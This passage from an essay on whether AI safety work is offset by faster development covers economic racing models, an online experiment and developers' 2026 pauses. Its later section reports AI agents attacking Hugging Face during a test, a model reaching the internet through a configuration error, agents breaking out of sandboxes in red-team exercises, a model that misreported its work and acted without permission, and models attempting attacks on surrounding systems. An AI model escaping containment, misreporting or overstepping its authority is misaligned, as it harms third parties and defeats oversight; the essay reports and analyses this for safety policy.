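| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 2,560 (from 1970) |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2,110 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 2,100 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 1,340 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 870 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 580 |

The two columns do not cover exactly the same flights. The Geneva records include almost any aircraft that can carry more than six passengers, so they count some deaths unrelated to airlines. The aviation data company Cirium counts only passenger deaths. Its *Flying safer than ever* puts these at about 1,000 in a typical year before 2000, 680 a year in the 2000s, 304 a year in the 2010s and 137 a year over the last five years.

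Fatal accidents per million flights also fell, from 6.35 in 1970 to 0.51 in 2019. Annual passengers rose from 310 million in 1970 to more than a billion in 1987, as Australian Aviation's *1987 A Boom Year for Air Transport* reported, and to 3.7 billion in 2016. Between 1968–77 and 2008–17, the risk of death per boarding fell about 23-fold, but deaths per year fell only about threefold, largely because more people were flying. Cirium estimates that airlines now carry about 5 billion people a year.

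Deaths in a single year are weak evidence of a trend, because one crash of a full airliner can account for most of the year's total. In 2025, fatal accidents fell from ten to four while deaths rose from 296 to 387, according to Mexico Business News' *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025*.

This history fits the U shape, but it does not show how much of the growth in flying came from greater safety. Incomes rose and fares fell over the same decades, so people would have flown more even if planes had become no safer. Jevons's figures for Scottish iron had the same weakness. The early half of the history is more convincing, because it is hard to imagine billions of people boarding aircraft as dangerous as those of the 1920s.

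Aviation also differs from Trammell's AI example because people can recover from its disasters. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, and investigators use it to make the next flight safer. The world could survive the dangerous middle years of flying, but it might not survive such a period with a technology whose first catastrophe made recovery impossible.

### Is the developer holding back?

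A developer can respond to a safety gain by going further only if fear of an accident had been holding it back. One reader of Trammell's analysis objected that AI developers were not meaningfully holding back, and perhaps never would. They might build and deploy as fast as they could until things went either very well or very badly. If so, safety work would reduce risk, because developers would not speed up in response.

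In the model, such a developer is already at its limit. With *k* = 1 and a limit of 9, that is any developer with an *S* of 10 or more. A reckless developer might also ignore the danger and deploy at the limit when *S* is only 2. Safety work does the most good when developers are this careless, since raising *S* to 10 would lift survival from about 0.01 to 0.41 with no rebound.

Trammell agreed that safety concerns did little to restrain developers in 2024, because systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, and that compensation was therefore probably weak. But he thought this had a good chance of changing. Developers who could build systems that would bring utopia if all went well, but that carried large risks, would have more reason to hold back. Safety work would then give them a reason to stop holding back.

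In the model, the same safety work could change from helpful to harmful as technology improves. If safety work doubles from 10 to 20 while the limit on *C* is 9, survival rises from 0.41 to 0.64. If better technology has raised the limit to 99, the same doubling lowers survival slightly, from 0.41 to 0.39, because the developer can now increase *C* further. Visible accidents, like higher stakes, could increase restraint. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that developers put more effort into safety after AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026.

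Trammell's argument holds if the danger grows along with the prize and developers recognize this. If the prize grew but developers still thought the danger was slight, they would push ahead as before, and safety work would keep its full value. The disagreement is therefore partly about developers' psychology, since someone can believe that AI will become extremely dangerous and still doubt that developers will slow down.

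The reader who raised the objection thought a future in which everyone is restrained was realistic. In that future, safety research finished years earlier could make developers less worried and so less careful. But he expected the greatest danger to come from whichever developer thought the risk was smallest, since that developer would press ahead while the others waited. Anything that helped developers agree about the risk would make such a world much safer. He thought a lot of technical safety research did this, because it shows people how dangerous systems are and how much each precaution helps.

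Trammell welcomed the point. His model covers only work that makes a system safer. Tests that reveal a system's dangers do not change *S*, and may lead a developer to choose a lower *C*. If most safety research has this effect, compensation matters less than his model implies. But one project can have both effects. Finding a dangerous flaw makes developers more cautious, and fixing it removes some of that caution.

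Trammell's model can produce a backfire, but he thought risk compensation is probably only partial in most cases. Researchers who measure safety improvements usually find some benefit, as they did with seat belts. He expected this because people are often close to the limit of what they would do anyway, and because they take time to respond, so risk is lower at least until exposure catches up.

The delay also makes compensation hard to detect. A safety researcher who sees no change in AI deployment a month after publishing a paper learns little, because a developer may not use the added safety margin until its next model. Trammell knew of no estimate of the effect's size for AI or other possible causes of human extinction, and wrote that he did not know whether it would be large or small for AI.

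## Does competition between developers make the offset larger?

The developer in Trammell's model has no rivals, so it can hold a system back without losing customers. Developers in a race cannot do that, so they might use up more of a safety gain trying to outdo each other. But the race might already have removed all their restraint, and then the safety gain would lower risk by its full amount. Economists have modelled both cases. In most of their models, competition raises total risk, but it does not always make the rebound larger.

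### Spending the gain on performance

Trager and colleagues treat AI development as a trade-off between safety and performance, much like an investor's trade-off between risk and return. The best performance a company can reach at each level of safety forms a frontier. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if no disaster happens, and so a better chance of beating its rivals.

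A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. Suppose two companies each sell a system with a performance of 50 and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The breakthrough lets each company either cut the chance to 4 per cent at the same performance or raise performance to 80 at the same risk. If only one moves to 80, the other loses its customers, so both may move to 80. The chance of disaster is then 10 per cent again, and neither company has gained on the other. Modeling Cooperation describes this as competition completely eroding the benefit of the safety insight.

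This stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. As with the limit on exposure in Trammell's model, companies at the boundary cannot respond to another breakthrough by increasing performance, so the whole gain lowers risk. The first few breakthroughs may therefore not improve total safety, while later ones improve it a lot. The boundary may move, since a safer system could encourage researchers to develop better technology, but Modeling Cooperation expects less compensation in that case than among companies far from the boundary.

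Total risk can even rise in this model, but only under two assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers quite restrictive. The safety improvement has to work at every level of performance, and one particular formula has to determine who wins the race. The first assumption resembles the condition for backfire with a single developer.

### Subsidies and the safety tax

Companies also have to pay for safety, often with the same computing power that they use to improve performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model in which competing developers buy computing power and divide it between the two. If *X* is the computing power spent on performance and *Z* the amount spent on safety, then

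performance = B × X^b

safety = A × Z^a × performance^(−θ)

Safety means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 9 is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. The exponents *a* and *b* describe how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing power, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent *θ* is the "safety tax", which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance.

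Suppose computing power becomes cheaper and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(*a* − *θb*). If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent when *θ* is 0.5 and worsen by 16 per cent when it is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found that for identical developers, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *a* ÷ *b*. Falling computing prices could therefore increase risk without any developer becoming more reckless, because safety doesn't keep up with performance.

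A government might respond by subsidizing one developer. It cannot easily make the developer spend the money on safety, because the same chips can be used for safety or capabilities. When the safety tax is high enough, a small subsidy makes disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy makes it less likely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can turn its resources to safety. Subsidizing a weaker developer to narrow the gap is a mistake when the safety tax is high, since close rivals neglect safety to get ahead of each other.

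Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidizing the more careful developer, which believes safety is harder to achieve. The subsidy typically improved safety if that developer was much more careful than its rivals, but often reduced it if the developer was only somewhat more careful. They computed these results for particular values instead of proving them in general, and they did not let developers enter or leave the race. The model also leaves out the dangers of only one company having advanced AI.

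### Rivals who wait for safety

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose once, so none can slow down in the hope that a rival will do the same. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A firm's speed ranges from 0, which is a pause, to 1, the fastest it can go, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that existing safety methods can handle without added danger. It rises at a constant speed *g*, below 1, and neither firm spends anything on it, so crowding out cannot occur.

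There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. They grow at a rate of *α* times the firm's own speed minus *β* times its rival's speed, where *α* is larger than *β*.

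Fudenberg and Koh focused on two ways the firms could behave. In *racing*, both always go at full speed. In *pacing*, both race until they reach the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If one firm is ahead, it usually waits for the other, and if both are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If safety is very far behind, however, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing.

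Racing and pacing can each be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its own plan. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If this is more than the rate of disaster, pacing cannot last. But a firm whose rival will race regardless would give up more profit growth by slowing down, (1 − *g*)*α*. If the rate of disaster lies between these two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The table shows the results when *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the rate of disaster is 0.3 anywhere above the threshold.

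| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Pacing needs a rate of at least | Racing needs a rate of at most | What can last at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In a similar example, Fudenberg and Koh calculated that a leader would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slowed until its rival caught up, and 0.3448 if it kept racing.

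In pacing, capability follows safety one for one. If safety progress speeds up from 0.3 to 0.6, the firms also double their speed and use up all of the added safety. The rebound in capability is complete, but the added risk stays at zero because the firms stay exactly at the threshold.

Trammell's developer can also double its exposure each time safety work doubles, but its chance of catastrophe then stays at 63 per cent. In his model, safety work only makes each step of exposure less dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the level of exposure that carries no risk. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether safety research can make some powerful systems harmless or only less likely to cause a catastrophe.

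When the firms race, there is no rebound of either kind, because both go at full speed however safe their systems are. Faster safety progress therefore brings them closer to the threshold. After 10 units of time they are 5 units above it if *g* is 0.5, but only 2 if *g* is 0.8. Safety progress may even help more than expected by making pacing possible, because switching from racing to pacing would remove the remaining risk.

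Faster safety progress always favours pacing in this model, but it does not always end the race. It does in the table because danger jumps to 0.3 as soon as the firms pass the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also considered danger that starts at zero and rises steadily with distance past the threshold. If it rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close *g* gets to 1. Racing firms then move above the threshold so slowly that they are never in much danger, and neither has much reason to stop.

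The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. If both overestimated it by the same amount, they would advance in step at a constant distance above the true threshold, and the danger would persist however fast safety progressed. Each firm also needs to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that if firms can hide new systems for a while before releasing them, one that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then lasts only if the delay before a rival finds out is short. Outside evaluators who track unreleased systems could shorten that delay, which matters for recent proposals to pace AI development. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and pacing would be easier if they also cared about harm to others.

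### How much does the race add?

Fudenberg and Koh show when firms race, but not how much more dangerous racing is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated this for a hypothetical period of rapid progress that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that takes longer reaches each level of capability with better protection.

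The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule gave them all the same research share, set to maximise their joint profits, that share would be 0.06 per cent. They would finish in 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The racing figures are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 per cent research share and then adjusted how much the labs gain from a head start until racing labs would choose that share. The figures for the common rule are results that depend on these assumptions.

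Gan identified two causes of the race. The first is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. The second is that each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe from any lab destroys all three. Economists call this an externality. The table shows what happens in the model when one or both causes are removed.

| Cause removed | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
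|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Contest | 0.33% | 12% |
| Externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Both | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent. Removing it after the externality closes only 39 per cent, because removing the externality has already closed much of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other, since a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives gains from speed three times as much relative weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap. When Gan assumed a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe for racing labs, the three figures fell to 69, 20 and 44 per cent, so the externality mattered more on average. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous should therefore attribute less of the race to the contest. If the assumed chance is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest makes racing labs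 choose a 50 per cent research share.

Gan also raised the protection that each month of safety research provides, to test how racing labs would respond to a safety gain. The rebound comes from comparing the labs' risk with what it would have been if their research share had not changed.

| Productivity of safety research | Research share | Risk at 50% research | Actual risk | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
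| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Labs speed up as safety research improves, but they keep most of the benefit. The rebound falls in the last row because research has reached its maximum share after 5 per cent goes to safety. Similarly, companies at the performance boundary cannot respond any further.

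When safety research is 1.25 times as productive, the labs under the common rule also raise their research share, from 0.06 to 0.22 per cent, and their risk of catastrophe falls from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent. Gan does not report the rebound in this case, but Gan's equations imply that the risk would have fallen to about 3.2 per cent if the labs had kept their old research share. The rebound therefore cancels almost two thirds of the expected reduction, compared with about a quarter for the racing labs. In this model, competition makes the rebound smaller but raises the chance of catastrophe from 4.9 to 66 per cent.

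This fits the idea that developers can only give up restraint they have. The coordinated labs hold back almost entirely because of the danger, so they speed up a lot when it eases. The racing labs have proportionally much less room to speed up. A policy that persuades labs to slow down could therefore lower total risk while increasing the share of each later safety gain that they offset by speeding up.

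Restraint by one lab helps less than restraint by all three. When only one lab adopts the coordinated research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Devoting more computing power to safety is also less effective in a race. If every lab had to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise research to the remaining 75 per cent, and risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

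More labs usually make the race worse. Two labs would spend 11 per cent on research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent chance. But Gan found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, releases come late and leave things out.

In this simplified model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot react to a rival's lead as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. It also earns nothing from customers during the race and ignores losses to anyone outside the industry. The numbers therefore illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together but are poor predictions of how long a real race would take.

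### A race with strangers

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

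A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the player had chosen Unsafe in, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the player's group. Lowering the maximum is like a safety gain, since it makes the same choices less dangerous. The main analysis covered 338 people.

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of Unsafe choices | Setback risk at that share |
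|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |

In the comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, players chose Unsafe about as often at 60 per cent as at 90. They chose it somewhat more often at 10 per cent, as risk compensation predicts. A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages are clear. Even so, the rebound in going from 60 to 10 per cent was only about 3 per cent. The 10 per cent group's setback risk was 6.4 per cent, and it would have been 5.6 per cent if they had chosen Unsafe as often as the 60 per cent group.

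Even this small response may not be real. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results, and it contained many more South Africans than the 60 per cent group (69 per cent compared with 23). The difference between the groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

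Players responded more clearly to each other. In the main analysis, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe was more likely to choose it next, although this effect was weaker in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance. There is less solid evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the claim behind the paper's title. That effect is statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the main analysis, and in the simpler versions players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers call these results exploratory and caution against reading them as cause and effect.

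An experiment like this can show whether people copy a rival's risky choices when they have money at stake, and whether a clear change in the odds affects how they play. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because the players could lose only a few pounds, they saw their exact risk on the screen, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made anyone respond more strongly to lower risk. Testing that would require a group with the same choices and risks but no rival.

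## Are safety concerns holding back AI deployment?

Trammell thought that fear of harm was barely slowing AI developers in 2024, so they had little restraint to give up. By the end of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed work over safety concerns. Most of the delays lasted weeks, and OpenAI resumed its paused training once it judged its protections good enough.

### What the developers held back

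OpenAI's longest interruption followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it checks.

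OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. It also explains that OpenAI was wary of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which it calls Critical. The company released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but planned to let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

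Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It then set teams of AI agents to break out of their sealed environments, and some of them reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not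 verified this.

OpenAI also cancelled a release, saying on 28 September that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to follow GPT-6 Astra within weeks. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI held the model back because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

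Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones.

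| What the developer held back | For how long | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models due for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs, and no internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, but GPT-6.2 came out seven weeks later | Better results on honesty and staying within its authority |
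| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

These delays are real but modest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the industry might delay much longer if its members acted together. In Gan's model, coordinated labs take 51 months longer than racing ones, and six weeks is about 3 per cent of that. Gan's figures are illustrative, and a company could delay every model by six weeks, but the comparison suggests that developers could show much more restraint.

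Fear of harming others may not explain every delay. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on GPT-6.1 as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product even if it never endangers anyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so its investors did not seem to mind the delay, though many things can move a share price in a day. Almost all the details come from the companies themselves, which benefit from looking careful. Still, OpenAI lost research time and gave up a planned release, which is better evidence of restraint than a statement of concern.

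### Safe enough to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk before the company deploys a model with a High level of dangerous capability. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development. Under a rule like this, safety work allows development and deployment to proceed. If OpenAI had finished its new safeguards two weeks earlier, it would presumably have restarted the large training run earlier too.

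The effect of a safety improvement on total incidents depends on whether a company has a more capable model that it is holding back for safety reasons. Suppose a company releases no model that causes more than 2 serious incidents per million tasks. Its current model causes exactly 2, and customers run 100 million tasks a year on it, so there are 200 incidents a year. A more capable successor causes 4 per million, so the company doesn't release it. Researchers then find a method that halves the rate for both models. If the company had no successor, incidents would fall to 100 a year. Instead, it releases the successor, which now causes 2 per million, and customers switch to it. Incidents stay at 200 a year, and the rebound is 100 per cent. If the better model also attracts 50 million more tasks a year, there are 300 incidents and the rebound is 200 per cent.

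The company in this example has followed its policy exactly, without anyone becoming careless, and under that policy a safety gain leads to a release. This is the kind of fixed risk target that Wilde attributed to drivers. A company with a gate has at least put its target in writing, although the word "sufficiently" doesn't set a numerical limit. OpenAI's leaders can also approve or reject the recommendations of the internal group that advises on safeguards, so the target may shift with their judgement.

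Whether this kind of offset matters depends on how strict the release standard is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace themselves use up every advance in safety without adding any risk. OpenAI does not claim that its own rule prevents all added risk. It judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which leaves some risk, and every release that just meets such a standard adds to the total.

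A company can also tighten the gate, using some of a safety gain to lower risk. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the detailed arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines covered only this stage of training, not use inside or outside the company. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*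 (2026) acknowledged that such requirements "slow the pace of model releases". If the company in the example above had lowered its limit from 2 incidents per million to 1 when the new method arrived, the successor would have stayed in the laboratory and incidents would have halved.

Astra's release shows how hard it is to tell whether a gated release raises total risk. OpenAI tested how often its models refused forbidden hacking requests that people had disguised to get past the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. If customers simply switched from Sol to Astra and the tests were a good guide, these risks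 would fall.

But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent and nobody closed the attacker's account, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59 per cent of the time with Astra and 99.5 per cent with Sol. The fivefold improvement then shrinks to less than twofold. Astra is also much better at hacking, so each success could do more damage. OpenAI counters this by monitoring accounts and restricting access, and these measures could matter more than the refusal rate. Nobody outside the company has enough information to combine these effects.

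OpenAI also plans to loosen some of its restrictions. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and said it would adjust them to interrupt legitimate work less often and to expand access for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI therefore intends better safeguards to lead to wider use. Some of that wider use would add no risk, since a monitor with fewer false alarms can let more harmless work through without letting more attacks through.

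OpenAI did not deploy GPT-6.1 because it was less safe than its predecessor in two respects. Safety improvements can presumably have the opposite effect, leading a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

A model kept off the market may still be used inside the company that built it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models that were better at mathematics, science and AI research than anything on sale, but harder to control. Some might never be released. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or to stop training even stronger ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the agents involved were taking an internal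 test. If companies hold back powerful models until control methods improve, the next safety gain would lead to more exposure as those models are released.

### Signs of weak restraint

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. Until then, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause is most valuable when a rival is close behind, so a company that gives it up is saying in advance that competition will outweigh some of its safety concerns.

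In November, Anthropic delayed its next model even though no rule required it to and Amodei described the race as close. The company was therefore willing to go further that month than its written policy required, but the policy may still be a better guide than the delay to what it would do if it were falling behind.

Anthropic has also taken a middle course between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone. In June it released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards for each. This approach lets a company earn money from ordinary uses while limiting who can reach the dangerous abilities, so caution costs it less than withholding the model entirely would. If safeguards later improve, the company could move abilities from the restricted version to the general one.

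The pace of releases suggests that safety concerns are not holding back deployment. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 about a month after GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and began offering another version in ChatGPT on 23 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the two companies as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. Scripps News noted that Anthropic had also kept releasing updates in the months before its announcement.

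A fast schedule is weak evidence on this question, though, because a developer can release models quickly either by ignoring danger or by having safeguards that keep up. OpenAI's pauses in training help to distinguish these cases. Its two pauses between mid-July and the end of November lasted less than four of about twenty weeks in total. For most of that time, something other than safety, such as computing power or staff, probably limited the pace, although the new controls also slowed work that never formally stopped. This suggests that safety concerns limit OpenAI's most advanced work some of the time, and that a safety gain would speed it up only at those times.

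### Training on human feedback

The best-known case in which safety research may have increased exposure predates these gates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which grew partly out of alignment research, turned models that continued a piece of text into assistants that followed instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and investment in AI surged.

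Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought it had done more good than harm and had sped up AI progress only a little. He argued that companies could have made nearly as good a chatbot by training a model to imitate examples of good conversation, and that they had strong reasons to adopt human feedback eventually, even if someone else had developed it. Holding RLHF back, in his view, would have left people underestimating what their models could do, so progress would have come later but more abruptly. He added that researchers needed the basic method to work before they could study harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people cannot easily judge.

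Critics objected mainly to the claim that the effect was small. In their view, ChatGPT's success drew in money and rivals, and even a modest improvement in how pleasant a chatbot is to use could decide whether it becomes a mass product. If human feedback caused ChatGPT to arrive a year earlier, the race that followed also started earlier. Christiano's argument about abrupt progress is also hard to test, because nobody knows how quickly companies would have discovered what their models could do.

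The dispute is about what would have happened without the safety research. If imitation would have produced much the same product a few months later, the research caused only those few months of extra exposure, but it caused far more if chatbots would otherwise have stayed unreliable for years. The first possibility seems more likely, because several companies were already working on chatbots and stood to make money from a useful one.

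Even a large effect would mostly not be risk compensation. Developers released chatbots because people wanted to use them, and Microsoft released its Bing chatbot despite visible faults, so a lack of safety evidently did not stop every company.

### What keeps customers away

Customers can also limit deployment. If hospitals and banks avoid AI because they do not trust it, a safer system will lead them to adopt it, even if the developer has never held anything back.

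Surveys often find that security worries rank first among the obstacles to deploying AI. Cloudera, a company that sells data software, surveyed nearly 1,500 IT leaders for *The Future of Enterprise AI Agents* (2025). Their most common concern about adopting AI agents was data privacy, named by 53 per cent. But 96 per cent planned to expand their use of agents within a year, so the concern was not stopping them. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, more programmers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent), yet 84 per cent used the tools or planned to.

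People who answer such surveys have usually already decided to consider AI. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney and colleagues (2024) analysed a broader US Census Bureau survey, covering businesses of every kind, and found that firms not using AI most often said it did not apply to their business. These answers date from 2023 and early 2024, when AI could do much less, but they still suggest that safety was not the main barrier for most firms, and a safer model would not have persuaded a business that saw no use for AI.

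Privacy is also a separate problem from alignment. A model that makes fewer mistakes doesn't help a bank that fears sending its customers' records to another company. The bank needs a contract, or a copy of the model on its own computers.

Fear of mistakes probably slows AI deployment most where mistakes do serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that safety limits how fast it is adopted in high-stakes uses. One of their examples is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's own tests, but when researchers checked it in practice, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals slow to trust the next tool. But hospitals were using this one before anyone outside the company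 had checked it properly, so their caution has limits.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a safety gain could greatly increase use where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose the update that cut serious incidents from 400 to 200 a year also brings in hospitals that had stayed away. They add 20 million tasks a year, which cause 40 more incidents at a rate of 2 per million. That is a rebound of 20 per cent if all incidents count equally. If hospital incidents are five times as harmful as the others, those 40 count as 200 and cancel the whole reduction in harm.

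Their argument also gives a reason to expect extra use to grow slowly. Hospitals have to get approvals, settle who is liable for errors, retrain staff and change how they work. A safer model removes only one of these obstacles, so the growth should take years and may be smaller than hospitals' stated fears suggest.

### What falling prices reveal

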